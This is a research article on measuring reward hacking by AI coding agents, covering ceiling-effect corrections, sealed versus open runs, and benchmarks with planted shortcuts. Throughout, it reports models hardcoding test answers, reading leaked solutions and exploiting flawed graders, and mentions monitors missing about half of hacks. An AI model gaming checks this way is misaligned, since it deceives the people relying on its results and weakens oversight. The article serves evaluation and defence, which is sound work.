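Two of Claude's three hardcoded programs failed even the visible tests according to the paper's table, or all three according to its text. Claude had stored the answers to only a few of the tests, and in many of these cases it then tried to write a real solution. A search for hacks only among passing programs would have found at most one of the three.

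On some of the ambiguous problems, the tests accept only one arbitrary choice among many correct answers, so an honest solution has almost no chance of passing. The agents hardcoded tests on four, three and two of the nine problems, which is too few to rank them. Gabor and colleagues compare these results with ImpossibleBench's, in which GPT-5 hacked almost none of the altered LiveCodeBench problems. They suggest that models may be more willing to hardcode one of several correct answers than a wrong one.

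### Less hacking in newer models

Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models in the same harness. Hacking showed no significant overall trend with release date, but it fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, which also hacked less as they solved more problems. The researchers warn that on a fixed benchmark, hacking may have moved to harder tasks without becoming rarer.

A ceiling effect could hide hacking in a later model. If the model could solve 90% of the 145 problems and had the same q0 as Sonnet 4, it would get stuck about 14 times and have a better than even chance of showing no hacks at all.

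However, hacking by Anthropic's reasoning models also fell on the ambiguous problems, where greater skill helps much less. This is some evidence of a real change in behavior, though it comes from only nine problems and the later models may have memorized the answers that the tests accept.

The dates make this a real possibility. The problems come from LiveCodeBench releases v5 and v6. According to a copy of the benchmark's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, v4 ends in September 2024 and v5 in January 2025. The 154 problems are probably the hard ones added after v4, from about September 2024 to April 2025. The full benchmark had 123 hard problems in May 2024 and has since doubled in size, so it should contain many more than 154 hard problems.

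GPT-5's training cutoff is September 2024, so nearly all of the problems are newer than its training data. But the May 2026 version of the paper also includes GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, whose cutoffs are at least seven months after the newest problem. For these two models, a low hacking rate could reflect restraint, skill or memory of the problems. The first version of the paper also came out shortly before both cutoffs, so their training data could in principle include descriptions of the test.

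### A design that would isolate memorization

No published study appears to have compared hacking rates on problems from before and after a model's training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared pass rates this way, and a similar method could work for hacking.

Researchers measured how far GPT-4o's pass rate on LiveCodeBench fell between problems from about five months before its October 2023 training cutoff and problems from about five months after. They then subtracted the change in two models with much later cutoffs. Those models could have seen both groups of problems in training, so any drop in their scores should reflect harder problems. The result, called a difference in differences, was 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet around its own April 2024 cutoff. When the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty, GPT-4o's figure barely changed, but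 Claude's fell to 7.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

To test for reward hacking, an evaluator could use two models of similar ability, one with a training cutoff in January 2025 and the other in January 2026. Both would attempt problems published between the two cutoffs, which only the newer model could have memorized, and problems published after both. People should rate the difficulty of the problems, as in Rajan's audit. The evaluator would then choose a group of problems from each period, with similar ratings, and offer the same shortcuts in both groups.

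Suppose that both models have a q0 of 30% and never hack when they could succeed honestly. The ratings are imperfect, so the later problems turn out to be slightly harder:

| | Between the cutoffs | After both cutoffs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, honest solve rate | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
| Newer model, honest solve rate | 85% | 60% | −25 points |
| Older model, hacking rate | 13.5% | 15% | +1.5 points |
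| Newer model, hacking rate | 4.5% | 12% | +7.5 points |

The newer model's hacking rate rises by 7.5 points. Comparison with the older model shows that harder problems account for 1.5 of those points and memory for the other 6. Without memory, the newer model would have solved 65% of the problems between the cutoffs and hacked 10.5% of runs instead of 4.5%.

Sealed runs would provide the honest solve rates and a way to check why the hacking rate changed. Memory raised the newer model's honest solve rate by 20 points. The model hacks 30% of the problems it gets stuck on, so being stuck less often explains the full 6-point drop in its hacking rate. If the drop had been smaller, memory might also have made the model more likely to hack when stuck.

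Detecting a 6-point effect with 80% power would take about 860 runs in each of the four combinations of model and problem group, or about 3,400 in total. Repeated runs on the same problem aren't fully independent, so the number needed would be higher.

The two models need similar ability because a change in difficulty barely affects a model near the ceiling. Suppose neither model has memorized anything and the later problems are one unit harder on the IRT scale. The older model's solve rate falls from 73% to 50%, which raises its hacking rate from 8% to 15%. If the newer model is much stronger, its solve rate falls only from 98% to 95%, and its hacking rate rises from 0.6% to 1.5%. The difference in differences is about −6 points, which would wrongly suggest that memorization had made the newer model hack more.

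Zhang and Stadie also had trouble with poorly matched models. Comparing GPT-4o with an older version of GPT-4, whose training data predated every problem in the benchmark, gave estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 points, but the two models' results over time weren't similar enough for a fair comparison. For GPT-5, the method gave an estimate of −11.9 points. They interpreted this as a failed assumption, because the comparison models improved more on the later problems than GPT-5 did.

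Researchers who can train a model themselves don't need to rely on dates. Zhang and Stadie also trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that differed only in whether made-up news reports about the forecasting questions gave the outcomes. Only the copy that had read the outcomes did clearly better on questions from before the artificial cutoff.

To test this for hacking, one copy of a model could train on the fixes for a benchmark's tasks and the other on the same number of fixes for different bugs in the same projects. Both copies would then attempt the benchmark's tasks with the same shortcuts available. If the first copy hacked less, the difference would directly measure the effect of memory. The original model would have to hack fairly often when stuck, or there would be too little hacking for memory to reduce.

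## Correcting a hacking rate for the ceiling

Evaluators can correct a hacking rate for how rarely the AI model got stuck, provided that it got stuck often enough. When psychologists and medical researchers correct test scores for a ceiling, they usually use the Tobit model. That method doesn't work for hacking rates, because there are no hidden hacks to recover when an AI model solves its tasks honestly.

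### The Tobit model

Suppose a memory test stops at 12 points. The Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin introduced in 1958, assumes that each person has a true score, y*, that may be higher than 12. The test records a score, y, that can't exceed the ceiling, c:

y* = βx + e

y = y* if y* < c, and y = c if y* ≥ c

Here x is something that helps predict the score, such as age, and β is the size of its effect. The last term, e, is random variation, assumed to be normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

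Software then finds the β and σ that make the recorded scores most probable. For a score below the ceiling, it uses the height of the normal curve at that score. A score at the ceiling counts as "12 or more" instead of exactly 12, so the software uses the probability that the true score is c or higher. That probability is 1 − Φ((c − βx)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, simulated people who improved by 5.0 points on average over five tests. When 43% of them reached the ceiling on the last test, the estimated improvement was 4.16 points with an ordinary analysis and 5.00 with the Tobit model. The researchers also analyzed real data from adults who tried four times to learn a list of 12 words. On the last try, 44% of the youngest group and 16% of the oldest got full marks.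 In the ordinary analysis, the youngest had learned less than the oldest (3.57 words against 3.81), but in the Tobit model they had learned more (4.30 against 3.96). Neither difference is much larger than its standard error, but the example shows how a ceiling can reverse a ranking.

### Corrected means and tests

Liu and Wang (2020), in *t-Test and ANOVA for data with ceiling and/or floor effects*, proposed a simpler correction that needs only the share of scores at the ceiling, r, and the mean and variance of the remaining scores, m and v. If true scores are normally distributed, r determines how many standard deviations the ceiling is above the true mean. Call that number k, and let λ be the height of the standard normal curve at k divided by 1 − r. Then

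corrected variance = v / (1 − kλ − λ²)

corrected mean = m + λ × (corrected standard deviation)

For example, if a test has a true mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and 20% of people hit the ceiling, the recorded mean is about 68.9. Deleting the people at the ceiling lowers the mean further, to 66.5, and reduces the standard deviation to 7.6. Here k is 0.84 and λ is 0.35, and the formulas recover the true mean of 70 and standard deviation of 10.

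Researchers can put the corrected values into a t-test, which compares two means, or an analysis of variance, which compares several. Liu and Wang tested this on simulated groups with equal true means, so every significant difference was a false alarm, and a sound test should give one about 5% of the time. Each group had 200 people, the scores in one group varied 1.5 times as much as in the others, and 20% of the reference group was at the ceiling.

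| Treatment of ceiling scores | False alarms, t-test | False alarms, analysis of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Use them as they are | 33% | 36% |
| Delete them | 93% | 96% |
| Tobit model | 11% | 13% |
| Corrected means and variances | 3% | 3% |

The group with more varied scores has more people above the ceiling, so the ceiling lowers its recorded mean more. The standard Tobit model did badly here because it assumes that all groups vary equally. When the groups did vary equally, all four methods stayed at or below about 5%.

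*Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) extends the Tobit model to comparisons of the same people at two times. The extended model allows scores to vary more at one time than at the other, and its false alarm rate stayed near 5%. In one simulation with 100 people and 30% of the first scores at the ceiling, the ordinary t-test had a false alarm rate of 46%.

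The Tobit model treats scores as cut off at the ceiling. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, prefer models in which scores approach the ceiling ever more slowly, as they do on an IRT curve. They also simulated standard tests without a Tobit correction and found that bias and uncertainty generally grew with the ceiling effect, though sometimes uncertainty fell as bias grew.

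### Why the Tobit model doesn't fit hacking

A score at the ceiling stands in for some higher true score. But if a model solves a task honestly, zero is the correct count of hacks for that run. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their memory study, using the example of alcohol consumption, where a nondrinker's zero is a true value and needs no correction.

Applying the Tobit model to hacking rates would push them in the wrong direction. Many hacking rates are zero, so an analyst would treat zero as a floor, and the Tobit model would give negative estimates for the true rates behind those zeros. The rate for a coding model that rarely got stuck needs to be corrected upward, because the model probably hacks more often when stuck than it does overall.

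Insurers take miles driven into account when they compare drivers' accident counts, because a driver with one accident in 1,000 miles isn't safer than a driver with two in 50,000. Statisticians call those miles the exposure. For q0, the hacking rate when honest work fails, the exposure is the number of runs in which the model would have failed if it had worked honestly.

### Dividing by exposure

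If the model never hacks when it could succeed honestly, q1 is zero and the formula for the hacking rate, h, becomes

q0 = h / (1 − s)

where s is the honest solve rate. Suppose model A hacks 2% of its runs and solves 90% of its tasks honestly, while model B hacks 8% and solves 50%. A looks four times as honest, but it was stuck in only 10% of its runs, so its q0 is 20%. B was stuck in half of its runs, so its q0 is 16%.

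This reversal depends heavily on q1 being exactly zero. For any other value, the evaluator first has to subtract the unnecessary hacks:

q0 = (h − q1·s) / (1 − s)

| Assumed q1 for both models | q0 of model A | q0 of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 1% | 11% | 15% |

If each model hacks one in every 100 tasks it could do honestly, then B, not A, has the higher corrected hacking rate. Model A's rate is much more sensitive to this assumption because A could have succeeded honestly in nine times as many runs as it was stuck in.

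Random error also affects the estimates of q0. With 500 runs per model, and q1 known to be zero, the standard error of q0 is about 6 points for A and about 2.5 for B. Each model would need roughly 5,600 runs for the 4-point difference to be twice its standard error. The difference between the raw rates, 2% and 8%, is statistically clear after 500 runs, but it doesn't show which model cheats more readily when stuck.

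Dividing by exposure sometimes gives an impossible rate, which means an assumption is wrong. In the audit that Jain describes, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix and passed in about 55% of runs, but failed only 27% of runs with the shortcuts closed. Dividing 55% by 27% gives a q0 of 204%, so if those figures are roughly right, q1 can't be zero.

### Estimating q0 and q1 together

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume a value for q1 can use tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model hacks 3% of runs on tasks it solves honestly 90% of the time, and 15% on tasks it solves 30% of the time. If q0 and q1 are the same for both groups, then

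3% = 0.1·q0 + 0.9·q1

15% = 0.7·q0 + 0.3·q1

Multiplying the second equation by three and subtracting the first gives 42% = 2·q0, so q0 is 21%. Substituting that into either equation gives a q1 of 1%.

These two groups are points on a graph of the hacking rate against the share of runs in which the model is stuck. A straight line through them reaches q1 where the model is never stuck and q0 where it is always stuck. The estimate of q0 is therefore an extrapolation, and it is much more reliable if the model is stuck in nearly all of one group's runs.

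If the solve rates are known exactly, the standard errors with 500 runs in each group are about 2.4 points for q0 and 0.9 for q1. The data would then be good evidence that the model hacks more when stuck, but q1 could easily be zero.

### Reweighting to a common difficulty

If an evaluator only wants to know which of two models hacks more on equally difficult tasks, it is enough to compare their hacking rates within each difficulty group and give each group the same weight for both models. Epidemiologists do this with age groups when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one.

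Suppose each model has an easy group of tasks, which it solves honestly 90% of the time, and a hard group, which it solves 30% of the time:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks on easy tasks | 12 of 400 (3%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Hacks on hard tasks | 21 of 100 (21%) | 56 of 400 (14%) |
| Raw hacking rate | 6.6% | 11.6% |
| Rate with both groups weighted equally | 12% | 8% |

Model C hacks more in both groups and has the lower raw rate only because most of its runs were on easy tasks. After reweighting, the gap is 4 points with a standard error of about 2.4. Most of that uncertainty comes from C's 100 hard runs, which now count for half of its rate.

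Tasks should be grouped by how often each model solves them, so a given task can be hard for one model and easy for the other. If people rated the difficulty instead, a stronger model would still get stuck less often within each group, and its hacking rate would still look too low. Human ratings are fine for predicting which model will hack more on a particular company's jobs, because the stronger model really does get stuck less often there. Neither method can give more weight to hard tasks for a model that has no runs on any.

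### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers often want to know how a treatment affects a group of people whom they can't fully identify. *Principal stratification*, which Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002, divides people by how some intermediate event would turn out both with and without the treatment. As *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) explains, the treatment can't change which group a person is in, so comparisons within a group are fair. But each person either gets the treatment or doesn't, so researchers see only one of the two outcomes.

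*Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* sorts people in this way by whether they would survive with and without telecare. Coding runs can be sorted similarly, with open shortcuts as the treatment and passing as survival:

| Medical group | Result with shortcuts open | Result with shortcuts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors | Pass | Pass |
| Protected | Pass | Fail |
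| Harmed | Fail | Pass |
| Never-survivors | Fail | Fail |

Only runs that would fail with the shortcuts closed count toward q0, and only runs that would still pass count toward q1.

The telecare paper assumes that treatment never reduces survival, so nobody is in the harmed group. The equivalent assumption here is that an open shortcut never turns a pass into a failure. If that holds, any run that fails with the shortcuts open would also have failed with them closed, so a hack in such a run counts toward q0. A hack in a passing run could count toward either rate. The assumption may not always hold, because a model might abandon honest work that would have passed and take a shortcut that fails.

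Counting only failed runs, where the model was clearly stuck, leaves out the runs it passed by hacking. *Identification of Causal Effects Within Principal Strata Using Auxiliary Variables* (2020) describes the general problem, which is that grouping people by the observed intermediate outcome doesn't generally give valid causal conclusions. In 500 runs, model B was stuck in 250 and hacked in 40 of those. If 30 of the hacks passed, the 220 failed runs contain only 10 hacks, which gives a hacking rate of 4.5% instead of 16%.

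Principal ignorability, a standard solution in medicine, would not help here because it assumes away the ceiling effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes it as the assumption that people with the same measured characteristics have the same average outcome whichever group they are in. For hacking, this would mean that among tasks with the same characteristics, a model hacks equally often whether or not it is stuck, which makes q0 equal to q1.

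Yuan, Feller and Miratrix (2018) used a closer counterpart to the method with two difficulty levels in *Identifying and Estimating Principal Causal Effects in Multi-site Trials*. They studied lotteries for places at special high schools in North Carolina, and wanted separate effects for students who would otherwise have gone to a low-quality school and those who would have gone to a high-quality one. The overall effect is a weighted average of the two, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. But the mix of students varied between the 38 lotteries, so they could estimate both effects by comparing lotteries, much as an evaluator can compare groups of tasks.

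The two effects could vary between lotteries but had to be uncorrelated with the mix of students, which Yuan and colleagues still call a very strong assumption. In coding, q0 could likewise vary between groups of tasks as long as it didn't tend to rise or fall with difficulty, though an evaluator would need many groups for the variation to average out.

### Using sealed runs to measure s

Every correction so far needs the honest solve rate, s, and the most direct way to estimate it is from the pass rate in sealed runs. If sealing makes honest work harder, this estimate is too low. The model then seems to have been stuck more often than it was, so dividing the hacking rate by exposure gives a q0 that is too low.

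This can happen because sealing removes legitimate help, such as the online documentation that the strict setup in Jain's post blocked. Suppose model A has a hacking rate of 2% and solves 90% of its tasks honestly, but passes only 84% of sealed runs because it lacks the documentation. Its estimated q0 would be 12.5% instead of 20%.

Looking for shortcuts that aren't there also takes time. Gui found that when models couldn't recover the fix from the project's history, they searched system folders, installed packages and temporary files. A model that uses up its time or allowed steps this way can fail a task it could have done. Closing one shortcut may lengthen the search. Evaluators can check for this by giving sealed runs more time and seeing whether the score rises.

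A leak that the evaluator missed has the opposite effect, because some sealed passes are then hacks, which makes both s and q0 too high.

The sealed runs also have to use the same settings as the open ones. Jain reports that Opus 4.8 scored 82.0% in sealed runs of SWE-bench Multilingual at its highest effort setting and 74.4% at its lowest. Dividing a hacking rate from the highest setting by the failure rate from the lowest would make q0 about 30% too low.

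Jain's scores also allow a rough correction of the gap between open and sealed scores. Closing a shortcut can only cost the model passes on tasks it can't do honestly, so the gap should be divided by the sealed failure rate:

| Model | Open score | Sealed score | Gap in points | Gap divided by sealed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | 51% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | 27% |
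| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | 1% |

If the gaps come only from hacking, the last column is a lower bound on q0, because hacks that still failed don't add to the gap. Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 have similar gaps, but Opus 4.8 successfully used a shortcut on about half of the tasks it couldn't otherwise do, and Composer 2.5 on about a quarter. These figures are rough, since Jain gives no error bars and part of each gap may come from lost documentation rather than hacking.

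The same calculation gives 18% to 20% for Opus 4.8 at its three lower effort settings, 42% at the second highest and 51% at the highest, so a q0 measured at one setting may not apply at another. Perhaps a model that works longer has more time to find a shortcut.

### Whether q0 is the same on all tasks

If q1 is zero, dividing the hacking rate by exposure gives the average q0 over the runs in which the model was stuck, even if q0 varies between tasks. That variation matters when an evaluator compares two difficulty levels to estimate q0 and q1, or applies q0 to a different set of tasks.

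Published results suggest that q0 is not constant. In the EvilGenie benchmark, Gabor and colleagues found that Codex hardcoded the tests in one of the 33 runs where it had no correct honest solution to an unambiguous problem, but in four of nine runs on ambiguous problems. If q0 were the same for both kinds of problem, chance would produce so many hacks on the ambiguous ones only about once in 200 times. For Claude Code, with three hacks in 84 runs and three in nine, the figure is about once in 90. (This treats the agents as stuck in all nine ambiguous runs. If they were sometimes not stuck, and hacked only when they were, the real difference is even larger.)

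Exploit difficulty also affects the hacking rate. Hacking fell as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* hid the answer more deeply. If harder programming problems are also harder to hack, as Khalifa and colleagues suggested, q0 would fall as tasks get harder.

That pattern would make the estimates from the method with two difficulty levels badly wrong. Suppose q1 is 1% everywhere, but q0 is 25% on the easy tasks and 15% on the hard ones. With honest solve rates of 90% and 30% as before, the hacking rates are 3.4% and 10.8%. Solving the equations gives a q0 of 14.5%, which is lower than the true value in either group, and a q1 of 2.2%, more than twice the true value.

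Those two hacking rates would not reveal the mistake, because a straight line always fits two points, but a third group could. In the original example, with q0 at 21% and q1 at 1%, tasks the model solves 60% of the time should have a hacking rate of 9%. If the observed rate were 14%, with enough runs to rule out chance, q0 or q1 would have to differ between the groups. A negative estimate of q1 is another warning sign.

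An evaluator can also test q0 directly by making both easy and hard tasks impossible in the same way. In ImpossibleBench, models successfully hacked the easy tasks more often than the hard ones.

### Bounds without a constant q0

If the assumptions are doubtful, it is better to report a range. Medical statisticians do this, for instance in *Partial identification of principal causal effects under violations of principal ignorability* (2024).

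The hacking rate h and the honest solve rate s are enough to give a range for the average q0, the rate at which the model hacks when stuck, in one group of tasks. The average q0 can't exceed h/(1 − s), which is its value if every hack happened when the model was stuck. If we assume that the model hacks at least as often when stuck as when not (q0 ≥ q1), q0 can't be lower than h, because h is a weighted average of q0 and q1. Without that assumption, q0 could be as low as zero whenever h is no higher than s.

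| | Hacking rate | Honest solve rate | Range for q0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 90% | 2% to 20% |
| Model B | 8% | 50% | 8% to 16% |
| Easy group in the two-level example | 3% | 90% | 3% to 30% |
| Hard group in the two-level example | 15% | 30% | 15% to 21% |

The ranges for A and B overlap almost completely, so their hacking rates alone can't show which has the higher q0. In the two-level example, the hard group alone narrows q0 to a range about 6 points wide, even if q0 differs on easy tasks.

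Similar reasoning gives a minimum for q1. Opus 4.8 hacked and passed in 55% of audited runs and would have failed 27% without hacking. Even if it hacked in all of that 27%, it also hacked in at least 28 of the 73 runs per 100 that it could have passed honestly, so q1 is at least 38%. Unlike the earlier estimate of 56%, this minimum doesn't depend on how much of the fall in the score came from hacking, but it still assumes that the auditor and the sealed score are right.

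### When nearly every task is solved

When the honest solve rate is 100%, q0 drops out of the formula. A model that would cheat whenever it got stuck would produce the same results as one that never would, so no correction can distinguish between them.

A few failures don't narrow the estimate of q0 much. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which leaves four failures. If it was stuck in only those four runs and hacked none of them, its q0 could still be as high as 53% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

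The honest solve rate is also too uncertain to divide by. Four failures in 642 runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.2% to 1.6%. If a model with that record hacked two of 642 runs, dividing by exposure could give a q0 from 20% to an impossible 180%.

Comparing two difficulty levels fails for the same reason. If a model solves one group of tasks 98% of the time and another 95% of the time, even the harder group is far from a 0% solve rate. With 500 runs in each group and the same q0 of 21% and q1 of 1%, the estimate of q0 would have a standard error of about 26 percentage points.

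*Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* recommends choosing a health questionnaire without a ceiling over correcting for one later, because "design trumps analysis in most scenarios". The same is true of hacking evaluations. In 100 runs on tasks that a model solves half of the time, it would get stuck in about 50, and if it hacked in none of those, the upper limit on its q0 would be about 6%.

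## What a hacking evaluation should measure and report

To learn how readily a model hacks when it is stuck, an evaluator has to get it stuck often and know how often that happened. Most of these requirements follow from that:

1. Measure the honest solve rate, s, on each task in sealed runs, with the same prompt, effort setting and time limit as in the open runs. If q1 (the hacking rate when honest work would succeed) is zero, a hacking rate of 2% means a q0 (the rate when honest work fails) of 4% at s = 0.5 and 40% at s = 0.95.
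2. Spread the tasks across the range of difficulty for the model under test. Tasks it almost never solves honestly measure q0, tasks it almost always solves measure q1, and a group in between can show whether either rate changes with difficulty.
3. Estimate difficulty from data without hacks, such as sealed pass rates or ratings that people gave before any model tried the tasks. Hacked passes make a task look easier than it is.
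4. Publish each task's date next to the model's training cutoff, and probe older tasks for memorized fixes. Results on memorized tasks belong in a separate row, because the model rarely gets stuck on them.
5. State the denominator. It also helps to publish the numbers of honest passes, honest failures, successful hacks and failed hacks, so that readers can calculate the rate they need.
6. Show that the shortcuts work, that the model can use them, and that the detector notices when it does. Otherwise a zero has several explanations besides restraint.
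7. Replace tasks as models improve. Once a model solves a group of tasks more than about 90% of the time, that group is useful mainly for measuring q1.

### How many runs it takes

An evaluator who finds no hacking needs at least 59 runs in which the model got stuck to conclude, with 95% confidence, that q0 is below 5%. If q0 were exactly 5%, each such run would have a 95% chance of containing no hack. The chance of seeing no hacks in n such runs would then be 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% when n is 59.

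The model won't get stuck in every run, so the total depends on s. The chance of a hack in any one run is 0.05(1 − s), and the number of runs, N, has to satisfy

(1 − 0.05(1 − s))^N ≤ 0.05

| Honest solve rate (s) | Runs without a hack needed to rule out a q0 above 5% | Runs per model needed to tell a q0 of 10% from a q0 of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | about 200 |
| 0.5 | about 120 | about 430 |
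| 0.8 | about 300 | about 1,100 |
| 0.95 | about 1,200 | about 4,700 |
| 0.99 | about 6,000 | about 24,000 |

(The last column gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if both models have the same s.)

Both columns assume q1 is zero. This is the cautious assumption for the middle column, because a higher q1 would only add hacks and make a count of zero less likely.

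A single hack raises the number of runs required in the middle column to about 190 at s = 0.5 and 1,900 at s = 0.95. An imperfect detector also raises it. The evaluator needs twice as many runs if the detector finds only half of all hacks, which is a realistic detection rate for the monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested on SWE-bench.

### Why repeated runs on one task count for less

These calculations treat every run as independent, but runs on the same task are correlated. The model may hack every time on a task with a tempting shortcut and never on a task without one.

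Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They use a standard adjustment:

effective number of runs = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. Suppose there are 120 runs, five on each of 24 tasks, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number of runs is then 40. At s = 0.5, seeing no hacks would rule out only values of q0 above roughly 14%, instead of 5%. Running each of the 24 tasks 50 times would cost ten times as much and raise the effective number only to 47. Running 120 different tasks once each would be a better use of the money.

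This applies when the evaluator wants to generalize to other tasks. If the evaluator only wants to know how often the model hacks these 24 tasks, repeated runs count in full. NIST's AI 800-3, a publication on the statistics of AI evaluations, makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy in general. It proposes mixed models. Future Ethics explains that these can separate the variation between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question.

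The evaluator needs to repeat sealed runs to estimate s for each task. Even five passes in five sealed runs are compatible with an honest solve rate as low as 55%, so pooling similar tasks is safer than relying on the estimate for a single task. An evaluator who picks hard tasks because the model failed them in a few sealed runs should remeasure s in new runs. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, so the first estimate of s will be too low, and so will the q0 calculated from it.

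### Checking the shortcuts and the detector

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) shows how often ordinary benchmarks contain a working shortcut. Three leading models were told to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them, and they could not see the graders' code. An AI judge discarded passes that were genuine solutions. In 409 of the tasks (22%), at least one model passed by hacking.

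The audit matters for both sealed and open runs. An evaluator who treats an unaudited benchmark as sealed may be counting hacks as honest passes. On the 78% of tasks where even models told to cheat found no working hack, a lack of successful hacks is poor evidence of restraint. The audit only covers hacks that those three models could find, and a stronger model might find more.

Laboratories run positive controls, samples that certainly contain the substance they are testing for, to make sure that a negative result means something. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes something similar for hacking. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a collection of about 750 coding problems called djinn. It has 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed grader, and one secure grader. A program that passes a flawed grader and fails the secure one may be a hack. (It may also be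 an honest program with a bug that the flawed grader missed, which accounted for many of the apparent hacks in one training run.)

EleutherAI wants to find out whether "canaries", easily hacked problems in an evaluation set, can warn developers that a model has started to hack during training. It has not reported a result yet. If a canary is also easy to solve honestly, a model that hacks only as a last resort won't hack it, so at least some canaries should be problems that the model can't solve honestly.

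A second control is to tell the model to look for exploits and compare the result with ordinary runs. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Qwen was able to find exploits, so its low rate probably reflects a weaker inclination to hack, though it may instead have solved many more of the problems honestly and had less need to.

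An evaluation should also estimate how many cases its detector misses. UK AISI did this by testing its cheating monitor on examples that people had identified by hand. The estimate may be too low if people mostly find the obvious cases.

### Planted shortcuts in Terminal Bench

An evaluation can avoid much of the difficulty of detecting hacks by planting shortcuts whose use software can record, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted shortcuts in all 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. They put a folder containing the task's reference solution and tests where the agent could find it, as if left there by accident. A file watcher recorded any access to those files.

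They ran five models with five different instructions, 2,225 runs in all. These are the results for three of the instructions:

| Model | No instruction | Vague warning about a vulnerability | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

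Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic condition, because a developer can ask a model not to hack but can't name a vulnerability that nobody has found yet. The warning roughly halved the hacking rate in four models, but Gemini hacked more with it.

The design has two advantages for studying the ceiling effect. Copying a leaked solution is about equally easy on every task, so the difficulty of the honest work can vary without making this shortcut harder. Also, Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never opened the folder when told not to, so those runs are close to sealed runs on the same tasks, and their pass rates would be a good estimate of s. The paper doesn't report those pass rates, but anyone could calculate them from the full public record of every run.

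Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder tasks. They sorted tasks by how long models took to solve them in the runs that prohibited the folder, which keeps most hacking out of the measure of difficulty. Forty tasks took up to five minutes, 27 took five to 15 minutes, and 22 took longer or were not solved by any model. But time is an imperfect substitute for an honest solve rate, and a longer task gives the agent more time to come across the folder. Half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, so hacking doesn't look like a last resort. Many agents may have looked around before starting and used what they found.

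The definition of a hack here is also quite broad. The note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid opening them. In one run without any instruction, Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. The software recorded this as a hack, which is correct by NIST's standard, but most users would be far less worried by it than by an agent that hid what it had done. However, the software records only the planted shortcuts, so the rates are lower bounds on all hacking.

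Four of the models also took two older tests, with 100 samples each. They hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often in the Terminal Bench tasks and least often in ImpossibleBench. A ceiling may explain part of the low EvilGenie rates, since those problems are old and Roth and colleagues don't say how many the models solved honestly. But a ceiling can't explain why GLM-5.2 ranked lowest on ImpossibleBench, where honest work never passes. Evaluators should therefore offer several kinds of shortcut and report a rate for each.

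### Planted shortcuts in data

Prasad and colleagues planted the shortcuts in BAITBENCH in the data itself. In one task, an agent has to predict a number, y, for each row of a table:

y = learnable signal + entity offset + noise

Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The offset is a random number that all rows from the same entity share, and nothing else in the data predicts it. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can easily get the offset by looking up an entity's past values. A second, held-out test contains only new entities. An agent that relied on looking up offsets does well on the public test and badly on the held-out one.

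Two AI judges decided which solutions were hacks, and the overall hacking rate was 57.1%. The median difference between public and held-out error was 1.005 in the hacked runs and 0.012 in the others. The labels are consistent with the scores, but this doesn't independently confirm them, because the judges saw both scores. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. They agreed least on the coin-flip task, where one found hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

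BAITBENCH also shows that a hacking rate can depend heavily on which runs are counted. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of the seven agents, 20.8%, compared with 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Kimi logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and its rate in the other 79 was 46.8%. An agent that barely attempts a task has little chance to hack it, so low effort can make a hacking rate too low, just as high ability can.

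BAITBENCH has no pass mark, so it has no honest solve rate. Adding a pass mark would be fairly easy, because the researchers generated the data and can calculate the best score that honest work could reach. They could then make the task easy by setting the pass mark well below that score, or impossible to pass honestly by setting it above, without changing the data or the shortcut.

### What existing guidance leaves out

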